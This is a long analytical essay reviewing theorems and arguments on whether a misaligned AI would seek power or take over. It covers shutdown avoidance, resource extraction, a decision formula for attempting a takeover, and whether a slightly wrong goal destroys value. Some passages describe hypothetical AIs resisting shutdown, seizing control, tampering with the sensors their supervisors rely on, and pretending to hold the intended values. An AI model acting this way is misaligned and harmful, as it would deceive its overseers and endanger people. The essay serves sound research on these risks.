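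A little concern for the region doesn't change the result. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ to the AI, the AI still extracts the region's resources whenever they would raise its score elsewhere above *u* + Δ. For example, an AI that could make 1,000 paperclips without the people's region and 1,100 with it would draw on that region unless the difference between the region's best and worst states was worth at least 100 paperclips to it. Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks correspond to a very large Δ.

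The result is sound, but it doesn't show that the AI would strip the region bare. Extracting resources could also mean putting one solar panel in a desert or trading with the inhabitants. The condition about usefulness limits the result further. If the AI has a satiable goal and the other regions can supply everything that goal requires, then *u* is already its maximum, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the AI to touch the people's region.

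A toy example, the Bit Universe, gives a bleaker picture. Each region is a row of binary digits. The AI can burn a digit, which yields a unit of energy and permanently ruins the digit, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives different weights to different regions. If it gives the people's region no weight, and the other regions have at least as many 0s as the people's region has digits, it burns everything there except perhaps one digit. If it gives the people's region some weight, it turns the digits there into 1s or burns them, and again leaves at most one 0. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s lose it in both cases, so an AI that values the region where people live can still destroy what they want there.

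### Counting goals

The other well-known proof relies on the number of end states an AI can reach by avoiding shutdown. In a simple case, a patient AI cares only about the state it ends up in, and there are four possibilities: shutdown, and A, B and C, which it can reach only if it keeps running. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that it will prefer to avoid shutdown. With a thousand end states, including shutdown, the chance would be 999 in a thousand.

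Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind without assuming that all goals are equally likely. If a goal gives the four end states four different scores, there are 24 ways of assigning those scores to the states. Shutdown gets the top score in six, and another state gets it in the other 18, so most rearrangements favour staying on, whatever the original scores. The theorem covers far more complicated environments, as long as the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others open, so most ways of assigning rewards to the states make it best not to die at once.

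Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they average over many possible reward functions, each of which gives every state *s* a reward *R*(*s*):

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here γ is the discount factor, and *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from *s*. The fraction in front converts this total into a reward per step. If every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, an AI in permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An AI about to choose between A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

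The theorem covers only agents that act perfectly in a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues conjecture from the result about shutdown that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. They also grant that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some rearrangements much more likely than others.

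### Do the counts predict anything?

In his neatest objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the AI does something harmless, like counting sheep. It can move between these states for ever but never leave the network. If Dreamland has 97 states, adding A, B and C makes 100 end states, and by the same count 97 goals in 100 would lead the AI to Dreamland. Either engineers could make a dangerous AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting states is a bad way to predict what an AI will do.

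The second is surely right, but the example also shows that a better argument would need to start from what the AI wants rather than from the number of states. A paperclip maximiser would find every part of Dreamland as bad as shutdown, because none of the sheep-counting leads to any paperclips. An AI that wants something in the outside world has a reason to stay on, however one counts the states, because it can bring that thing about only while it is running.

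Thorstad also doubts that we can learn about real goals by rearranging them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who enjoys robbery, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have turned out like that. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements rank a crime highest, but the helper is no more dangerous than before. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about AI designers, although what matters is the goals that AIs will have after people have tried to choose them.

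This is a good objection to using the theorems on their own. The argument then depends on how training produces goals, and Thorstad's evidence on that is weaker. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which is evidence that such a model understands the problem. It is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do. Tests of how current models behave when they have a chance to gain power are more directly relevant to that question.

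Gallow instead grants that an AI's goals are random. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires assign a value to every way the world could be, with each value independent of all the others. In any single choice between two actions, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

With three or more actions, there is a small bias towards those whose results are more certain. An action that leads to one known world has the full value of that world, which might be very high or very low. A gamble's value is an average over several worlds, so it tends to be less extreme. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, so Sia is more likely to choose an action with a certain result. In Gallow's illustration, the most predictable of three actions has a 38 per cent chance of being chosen and the least predictable 29 per cent. This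 bias has little to do with power. Gallow remarks that if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, her survival might leave more to chance than her death.

When Sia makes a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards early choices that leave more choices open later. In the example with four end states, if Sia is equally likely to pick each one, the chance of staying on is three in four, because three of the four plans begin that way. But plans for gaining power may be less predictable, which counts against them, and in a discussion of the draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow admitted to having no idea which of the two biases would be stronger. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping the same desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

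Gallow's results depend heavily on Sia valuing each outcome independently. If she loves a world with a million paperclips, we learn nothing about how she would feel about a million and one. Real goals are rarely like this. Someone who wants a thing usually wants similar things nearly as much, and often wants more of it, which is why money and energy are useful to so many people. So Gallow shows that instrumental convergence doesn't follow from rationality alone, but not that it fails for the kinds of goals an AI might plausibly have.

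The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. Tarsney also assumes random goals, and treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of results, each with some probability. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving AI can normally do nothing and still get whatever would have followed its death.

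Most pairs of positions are harder to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the AI can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. Which position is better depends on how many of the four outcomes would satisfy the AI.

| The AI's values for the four outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one to a half |
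|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't use the relative power of the two positions to predict which one a maximiser would choose without knowing something about its goal. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would make this possible.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. So instrumental convergence predicts little about AIs in a crowded world where nobody can hope to control everything, but a great deal about an AI with a good chance of near-total control. Tarsney adds that even such an AI might not seek power if its prospects were already very good or if seeking power had serious downsides for it.

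### Power that hurts nobody

An AI could gain all this power without anyone losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People have reason to fight over power only when they want different things and won't give way.

Turner has described a more extreme case, in which an AI and all of humanity live in separate halves of a universe. Once people have given the AI its goal, nothing in one half can affect the other. Each side's utility is the sum of what it gets from the two halves. If the AI judges its actions only by what they cause, it has no reason to attack people or seek power over them, because nothing it does can change how much the human half adds to its utility. If its goal is wrong, it may fill its own half with paperclips. People would then lose whatever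 good a better goal would have produced there, but nobody would be hurt, because all the people live in the other half.

In terms of the resource model, Turner has removed every action that could extract anything from the people's region. The case is useful because it separates two losses that the paperclip story combines. An AI with a wrong goal wastes the part of the universe that it controls. It kills people only if they are in that part or have something it could use, and on Earth both are true.

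### When taking over is a gamble

Whether an AI would act on such a motive also depends on its chances of success. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined the hypothesis that suitably strategic agents will, by default, have reasons to gain and keep power. He has since distinguished an AI that could take over very easily, in many different ways, from one that would have to risk failure.

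Let *B* be the value to the AI of the best future it can expect without a takeover, *T* the value of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *p* the chance of success. The AI does better by trying if

*p* · *T* + (1 − *p*) · *F* > *B*.

If we set *T* at 1 and *F* at 0, this becomes *p* > *B*. An AI that was certain to succeed would take over even if people were already giving it 99 per cent of what it wanted. With an even chance of success, it would try only if it expected cooperation to get it less than half of what it wanted.

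Carlsmith's account also includes inhibitions, which are things the AI would rather not do to gain power, such as killing or lying. These protect people much better when takeover is hard, because an AI with only one workable plan may find that it requires something the AI won't do. If the AI has a thousand workable plans, it can probably find one it doesn't mind. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning might apply even to a very virtuous superintelligence, which could find a lawful and gentle way to take charge unless it objected to takeover itself.

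If value is fragile, a future run by people might also be worth almost nothing to the AI. *B* would then be close to zero, and a takeover with even a 5 per cent chance of success could be worth attempting. People could raise *B* by offering the AI a share of the future, if it could trust them to keep the bargain. Needing allies would also make a takeover less attractive. If ten AIs with linear goals had to cooperate and split the proceeds equally, *T* for each would fall from 1 to 0.1. An AI that could expect 0.05 by keeping the peace would then join only if the plot had a better than even chance of success.

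So far the easy case, in which an AI can take over without risk, looks very bad for people. Whether anyone survives depends on what the AI does afterwards.

### What the Earth would cost

An AI would seem to give up very little by sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky's figure for the Earth's share of sunlight, about 4.5 parts in ten billion, follows from simple geometry. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *r*, about 6,371 kilometres, at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres. Its share is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius *d*, which is (*r* / 2*d*)². An AI could surround the Sun with solar panels, leave a gap for the Earth, and lose less than a billionth of the energy.

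An AI that doesn't care about people at all would still lose some resources by leaving them even a small share. Yudkowsky compares asking it to leave people what they need to asking a man with 170 billion dollars for 77 dollars, which is the same proportion. Rich men don't give that much to everyone who asks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a similar answer to the physicist Frank Tipler, who expects powerful AIs to leave people alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. They reply that an AI could use the Earth as well as the asteroids, and would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. The Earth would yield a lot, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things.

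The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks it is extreme to assume that an AI would be completely indifferent to people. He defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would devote to helping weaker agents get what they want. People collectively seem willing to devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. They kill cows for a purpose, but many of them care at least slightly about what happens to cows. If an AI used even a trillionth of its resources to help the people who already exist, they could live well. Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that AIs will fall below that level, when the only intelligent species we have observed is at least a million times kinder. Kindness on this scale takes so few resources that training would hardly select against it, and developers train AIs to imitate people and to be kind to them. Christiano still gives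 an AI takeover about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, partly through rapid industrialisation and conflict.

A trillionth is less than the Earth's share of the Sun's output, but whether it is enough to save the Earth depends on how much else the AI could use. Suppose the AI values sparing the Earth at a fraction *w* of everything else it could achieve, and would give up a fraction *c* of that same total by sparing it. It spares the Earth if *w* is greater than *c*, so the more it could gain elsewhere, the less concern for people it needs. If the AI could only ever use the Sun, *c* would be 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a *w* of one trillionth would be 450 times too small. If it could use 100 billion similar stars, *c* would be 4.5 × 10⁻²¹, and the same *w* would be more than 200 million times larger than necessary.

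An AI that left people free would give up some sunlight, and those people might also build a rival that took everything from it. If the chance of that were even one in a billion, the risk would outweigh a trillionth part of concern for people a thousand times over. The AI would therefore have to make people harmless before it could be kind to them. A sufficiently powerful AI could perhaps do this without killing anyone, but people would have no say in how it did so.

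### Caring about the right thing

Yudkowsky's main reply is that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours, they understood one another through empathy, and evolution didn't go on optimising them for long once they had become clever. He sees little reason to expect the same from machine learning. Christiano answers that a long list of separate causes suggests the opposite, because other kinds of minds would probably have helpful accidents of their own. He partly accepts the point about evolution, agreeing that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

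Soares has a different objection that is harder to answer. He accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks an AI with some vaguely similar concern would probably spend those resources on something else. Soares might pay five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same five dollars could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. Even if a project needs few resources, an agent may not carry it out if it can spend them on something similar that it likes better.

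Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement. They argue that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI's other preferences would distort any concern it had for people, just as human conservationists might rid nature of mosquitoes that kill children if they could. The AI might preserve people in an altered form that it preferred, grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

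They are right that a small amount of concern must be directed at the right thing, and the logarithmic AI that gave people a thousandth of everything had a correct picture of human good built into it. But people stay alive in several of their examples. In one, an AI governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s, and in another it builds them a small habitable world and satisfies their cruel wishes along with their kind ones. These futures are bad, and a terrible waste of a universe, but the argument is still stronger against the hope that slight concern would give people a good future than against Christiano's claim that it might keep them alive. Soares isn't sure whether he would put his confidence above 90 per cent.

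### What trade adds

Some writers expect AIs to spare people out of self-interest. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall have argued that cooperation and trade are useful for nearly any goal, so a clever AI would behave ethically to benefit from them. The economic principle behind this is comparative advantage, which implies that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 cables in an hour, and a person can make one chip or ten cables. In a ten-hour day the person makes 100 cables and sells them to the AI for half a chip each. The person ends up with 50 chips instead of the ten they could have made alone. The AI gives up 50 chips but saves the hour it would have needed to make the cables. It can make 100 chips in that hour, so it gains 50.

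The calculation assumes that the person keeps the land they live and work on. If the AI could put a machine there that made 1,000 chips a day, it would gain far more by taking the land than by buying the cables. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people for things it can't take by force, but no reason to leave them anything it can. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model, an agent likewise trades and cooperates only as long as this brings in more than force would. Trade therefore protects people best while the AI is still weak enough to need them, which is also when a takeover would be risky for it.

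Soares allows that even an AI that didn't care about people at all could keep records of their brains, because distant aliens might one day pay for copies. Storage would take very few resources. He doubts that this is much comfort, since most of the people he meets would still call it death.

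## Is a nearly right goal nearly as good as the right one?

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* gives the standard argument that an AI whose goal was right in every respect but one could produce a future just as worthless as an AI that cared only about paperclips would. He writes that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals reliably and in detail.

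### Leaving one thing out

The essay supports this with imaginary minds. One has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third values everything people do except conscious experience, and it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

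The wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and not even all humans have it. If nothing in the future has that wish, nothing will work to bring such a universe about. This is a reply to people with broad sympathies, who might object that an alien civilisation could find great value in its own goals and that it is bigoted to call it worthless. Yudkowsky doesn't object to strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and says that is how the future looks if things go right.

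Yudkowsky argues that a clever agent need not develop boredom just because exploring is useful. In his view, a maximiser explores only while exploring helps it, and then keeps using the best option it has found. A diner who cared only about the quality of each meal might try forty restaurants and then order the same dish every night for ever.

Yudkowsky says in the essay that more than one "single blow" could destroy all value. He does not say that every blow would, though people often read the claim more broadly. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most. It adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. That suggests a mind could differ from ours in many other ways and still make a future worth having.

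### Faces with noses

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, objects that all these examples remove a whole dimension of value. In her earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, she compares forgetting to mention consciousness with forgetting to say that faces have nostrils. A person describing a face from memory might leave out the nostrils, but a machine that learns from photographs almost never does.

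In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) shows eight faces from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist. She didn't select them, and all have noses, though she did once see a face made of neon green goo. She argues that Yudkowsky's examples show only that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", and that they are little evidence about the smaller errors one would expect from a system that learns values from a lot of data.

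Grace calls the distance between the AI's values and the intended ones *d*, and argues that it needn't be zero. People's values already differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range should produce a future no worse than one run by somebody else. This is less comforting if other people's ideal futures would be poor by one's own standard. More data would make *d* smaller. Grace also says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic. Would it be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy?

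A simple calculation supports her about weights. Suppose a good future needs both joy and discovery, and the AI spends a share *x* of its resources on joy and *y* on discovery, with *x* + *y* = 1. Let the true utility be 2√(*xy*), which is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when either is missing. An AI that gives joy a weight of *v* and discovery a weight of 1 − *v* maximises *x*^*v* · *y*^(1−*v*). Its best plan is to spend exactly *v* on joy, which yields a true utility of

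2√(*v*(1 − *v*)).

The loss is small for moderate errors in the weight and total only when discovery is left out of the goal altogether. The correct weight is 0.5. The AI still achieves 98 per cent of the possible value at 0.6, 60 per cent at 0.9 and 20 per cent at 0.99. At 1, where the goal no longer includes discovery, it achieves nothing.

Even leaving an ingredient out entirely need not be a disaster. If the true utility were √*x* + √*y*, an AI that ignored discovery would still achieve 71 per cent of the maximum. With a hundred ingredients combined in the same way, ignoring one would lose half a per cent. So the damage depends on whether losing one ingredient also ruins the value of the others. Consciousness is Yudkowsky's strongest example because losing it plausibly would, since there would be nobody for the rest to be good for. A future without boredom is harder to judge, since some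 people would regard an endlessly repeated moment of bliss as excellent.

### What an optimiser looks for

Soares replied to Grace on Twitter that he would be interested when the "maximally-facelike image" looked human. A program that generates portraits draws typical faces, which look like people. A program that scores images for how face-like they are can instead guide a search for the highest score. That search covers every possible image, including ones unlike anything in the training data, and it tends to end in patterns of noise that the program rates very highly. A maximiser likewise uses its concept of a good future as a score to maximise.

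Suppose an AI has learned to judge plans accurately, except for one in a billion that it wildly overrates. Someone who picked a plan at random would almost certainly avoid the overrated ones. A maximiser that scored a trillion plans would find about a thousand overrated ones, and it would choose one of them because they had the highest scores.

Some of Grace's defenders answer that nobody uses these systems that way. A portrait generator set to its most typical output produces an ordinary face. People make friends with those they meet, rather than searching for whatever being would most strongly trigger their sense of a potential friend, and they would be wary of a stranger engineered to be irresistible. This is a reasonable point about people, and perhaps about many AI systems, but it amounts to saying that the AI wouldn't be a maximiser, and Soares's objection would still apply if it were.

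Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors do little harm. Suppose the AI's utility function never differs from the true one by more than ε on any outcome. Then the AI overrates its own choice by at most ε and underrates the best outcome by at most ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best outcome. (Other theorems cover less accurate proxies.) But they expect a different kind of error, in which the goal is almost perfect for situations people can easily judge and completely wrong for some others.

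In their main example, an AI tampers with the sensors that its supervisors rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If developers train the AI on human ratings, and people rate outcomes by what the sensors show, the tampered scene gets the highest rating, and more ratings of the same kind won't fix this. This is a better answer to Grace than the missing nose, because the error looks small but does enormous damage. It also weakens her analogy, because people are so good at recognising faces that their labels are nearly always right, but they are much less reliable at recognising a good future.

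The same thing can happen in the example of joy and discovery. Suppose an AI's concept of discovery includes convincing fakes, which take fewer resources to produce than real discoveries. It will spend half its resources on joy and half on fakes. The true utility will then be zero, even though the AI's goal includes every dimension and gives each exactly the right weight.

Grace herself allows for a worse case, in which training produces an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Its real goal could then be almost anything, and *d* could be enormous.

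### How far off is slightly wrong?

Carlsmith defines value fragility more carefully, as a claim about any two agents. If the values they would endorse after suitable reflection differ slightly, then by default a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will be quite low in value according to the other's.

The claim that value is fragile is separate from the claim that agents who start out slightly different will end up with different values after reflection. Carlsmith points out that either could be true without the other. Perhaps a wide range of people and AIs would converge on the same values after enough reflection. Small initial differences would then do no lasting harm, even if value is fragile, provided the AI reflected before it acted. Or perhaps their values would still differ after reflection, but the best futures according to those values would be much alike. A small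 initial difference leads to a large loss only if both reflection fails to remove it and value is fragile.

Carlsmith also worries that the paperclip example makes fragility look too obvious, because a paperclip maximiser's goal is very different from ours. A fairer test would be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In everyday work, it might behave almost exactly like an AI with the right concepts. Carlsmith thinks it would take fairly extreme optimisation to make the two behave very differently, and regards how much as an open question.

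His definition still depends on the word "slightly", which means nothing until someone chooses how to measure the distance between goals. A reader of Grace's earlier post objected that two goals that seem close to a person may be far apart in the way an AI represents the world. Whether value counts as fragile also depends on the measure chosen.

| How one measures the error | A goal that counts as nearly right | What a powerful maximiser does with it |
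|---|---|---|
| Largest misjudgement of any outcome | Never wrong by more than 1% of the full range | Loses at most 2% of the range |
| Share of everyday cases it misjudges | Wrong only about tampered sensors | Tampers with the sensors |
| Length of the correction it needs | One minus sign out of place | Seeks the worst possible outcome |

Value isn't fragile by the first measure, as a two-line proof shows, but a nearly right goal can be catastrophic by either of the others. The first measure needs a fixed scale, because doubling every score makes no difference to what an AI does. Much of the disagreement between Grace and her critics comes from this difference between the measures. Training reduces errors on the cases that developers can collect and judge, but the proof's guarantee requires small errors on every outcome that the AI could bring about. Nobody has shown that the first kind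 of accuracy leads to the second, and the example of the sensors is a reason to doubt it.

### When nearly right is worse than completely wrong

The worst result of an error considered so far is a future worth nothing. In an essay on near misses for his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that a nearly right goal could be much worse than that. An AI that aims at human values and narrowly misses might create vast numbers of creatures that can suffer, while a paperclip maximiser would have no particular reason to create minds.

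In the purest case, which Tomasik calls SignFlip, engineers give an AI a perfect representation of human values and tell it to maximise them, but a cosmic ray flips the sign in the computer's memory and the AI minimises them instead. A more precise description of what people care about lets the AI produce the opposite more precisely. Tomasik calls this a toy example, but people do make similar mistakes. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email asking him to change his password. An aide meant to warn that it was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", which did harm that a reply of gibberish would not have done.

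His other example seems more realistic. If people asked an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its concept of a happy mind was slightly wrong, it might create astronomical numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer far less than if the sign of the AI's goal had been flipped, because the AI wouldn't be trying to cause suffering. Engineers could guard against a sign error with independent teams and error-correcting memory. A faulty concept of happiness would be harder to catch, since the creatures might pass every test of happiness the designers had thought of.

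Tomasik concludes that alignment work could at first increase the risk of a near miss. Without any such work, an AI's goal would be nowhere near human values, so a near miss would be very unlikely, and if the work were perfect there would be no miss at all. The risk must therefore peak somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

How much the risk of a sign flip matters depends on what one values. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. An AI that opposed suffering could at best remove that millionth, while the same AI with the sign of its goal flipped would create the maximum. On this rough calculation, giving an AI that goal does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million. The calculation favours giving an AI the goal of increasing happiness, because the universe has very little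 happiness compared with what it could have. A flipped AI could remove only that small amount, while one that worked as intended could add far more.

Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. A paperclip maximiser might run simulations of suffering animals because they were useful for its research, and nothing in its goal would discourage it. An AI with roughly human values might at least avoid causing the worst kinds of agony. His uncertainty seems right. But the argument does show that the future's value need not simply fall to zero and stay there as the error in the goal grows. It could drop far below zero for goals close to the right one and rise back to zero for goals that have nothing to do with people.

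### Knowing what people value

It therefore matters how well an AI can learn human values. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines asking a genie to get one's mother out of a burning building. If the wish specifies only her distance from the building, the genie may throw her out. The wisher also cares about her life, her health and countless other things, and a wish that omits any of them could be disastrous.

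Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made specifying human values much easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant instead of what they had literally said. Barnett distinguishes specifying human values in a form that others can use from understanding them and from caring about them. An AI could understand our values but lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good or bad, nearly as well as an average person could. A later model might therefore serve as the utility function that people couldn't write down themselves.

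In a note he added to the essay on wishes in 2024, Yudkowsky replied that he never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to understand or predict what people value, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes it harder to get an AI to want the right thing. One person on his side remarked that another very short way to specify human values is to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. People have always had access to such advice, but it has never given a machine the motive to follow it.

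Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising human value. But in a later discussion in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argues that the simple explanation of GPT-4's behaviour, that its good conduct generalises as a person's would, is more plausible than the explanation that it understands morality without caring about it at all. He grants that this doesn't settle how smarter-than-human AIs would behave.

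Soares makes a different objection, which would apply even to an AI that cared. He says the hard part is singling out concepts that remain good when something optimises them strongly, and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does isn't enough for that, because a person's answers are mostly about familiar situations. Barnett thinks Soares underrates how subtle GPT-4's moral judgement was, and doubts that a standard ordinary people couldn't meet is reasonable.

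Barnett is right that language models have made one class of errors much less likely, because competent developers no longer have to write out a list of values and hope that it includes boredom. But a score that agrees with people's judgements in ordinary conversations could still be wrong about cases where sensors have been tampered with. His evidence is therefore much less reassuring about a maximiser than about a system that misunderstands what people want.

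### Partly aligned

In the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No", and add that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic. They think someone who knew what they were doing could design an AI with some tolerance for error that still led to an excellent future, but they reject the inference that a partly aligned AI would lead to a partly good outcome. An AI might be nice 95 per cent of the time today for many reasons that wouldn't carry over once it had the power to do as it liked. The figure describes its behaviour only in the situations it has met so far, which may not be the ones that matter.

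*Losing the Future*, another page of the supplement, extends the worry beyond survival. It considers the optimistic case in which AIs come to value happiness. People care about many other things, so galaxies filled with copies of one happy arrangement would still be a great loss. That loss would be different from human extinction, though, and a partly aligned AI might cause one without the other.

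Grace's earlier post offers another reason for hope, that people may be able to fix mistakes as they go. Corporations and political systems already pursue goals that don't match what people want, and laws and social pressure hold them partly in check. If no AI takes over suddenly, the outcome depends on whether people correct an AI's errors faster than its influence grows. Suppose the harm it does is proportional to both its error and its influence, and its influence doubles every year. If people halve the error every two years, the harm still doubles every two years. If they halve the error every six months, the harm halves every year.

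Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradual progress would help this much. They argue that researchers could learn a lot from weak AIs, but that these would differ in many critical ways from the first AIs powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible. Grace's argument about a race also depends on people being able to see the errors they need to correct. They would notice an AI whose values left out boredom, but they would see nothing to correct in one that had learned to make everything look fine.

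## What has been proved about maximising an imperfect goal?

Grace and her critics argue mostly from examples, which can't settle how much value would be lost by maximising an imperfect goal, because each side can choose its own. A few researchers have built simple mathematical models and proved what happens in them. The proofs cover goals that leave something out, goals that score a few outcomes wrongly, and goals that include everything people want but with the wrong weights. The results depend heavily on the assumptions in each case.

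### A goal that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proposed a model that later work builds on. A person wants a robot to improve the world and cares about several features of the world, such as health, friendship and clean air. More of any feature is always better. The person can't write them all down, so the robot gets a proxy goal that depends on only some of them. Every state of the world requires some amount of resources, which rises whenever any feature rises, and the robot can bring about only states that require no more than a fixed amount. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

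Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot maximises the proxy and the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its floor. Suppose the proxy omits clean air, and the world has settled with air quality above its floor. The robot could let the air get slightly worse and spend the freed budget on a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot can't have maximised it yet.

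The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches for improvements. The reasoning resembles Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof about regions of the universe, but uses features instead of regions.

The paper's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

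Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16, and no feature can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four features are at 5. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at zero. The total is then about 14, less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features the designers chose for the proxy.

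### Happiness without beauty

Driving a feature to its floor isn't always a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when it is, using an example small enough to check by hand. People care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and the budget is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state within the budget has equal amounts of both. Each term is then 10, so *x* and *y* are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64.

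Now suppose the AI's proxy is happiness alone. The AI drives beauty to zero, where the second term is still 1, which leaves 19 for the first. Happiness rises to about 4.25, and so true utility is also about 4.25. Near the end, each further bit of happiness uses up about 19 times as much beauty, which is a terrible trade for people. The AI makes it anyway, because losing beauty doesn't lower its score.

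Whether people end up worse off than before depends on where they started. If happiness and beauty were both at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both were at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. So an AI that destroys all beauty can leave people a little better off by their own standard, though far short of what they could have had.

### How low is the floor?

Another theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition for the loss to be arbitrarily large, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, however low, the set of states that reach that level and fit the budget, ignoring the floors, does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or makes the result bad. The condition tends to hold when further changes bring diminishing returns or use more and more of the budget.

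The theorem states that, given Compactness, for any level of true utility, maximising the proxy will eventually take the world below that level and keep it there if the floor of some omitted feature is low enough. If the floor for beauty in Neth's example were lowered to −10, the AI would take beauty there. Happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, while true utility would fall to about −5.7. Happiness can never go above 4.33 however far beauty falls, so lowering the floor further would do more harm for almost no gain in the proxy.

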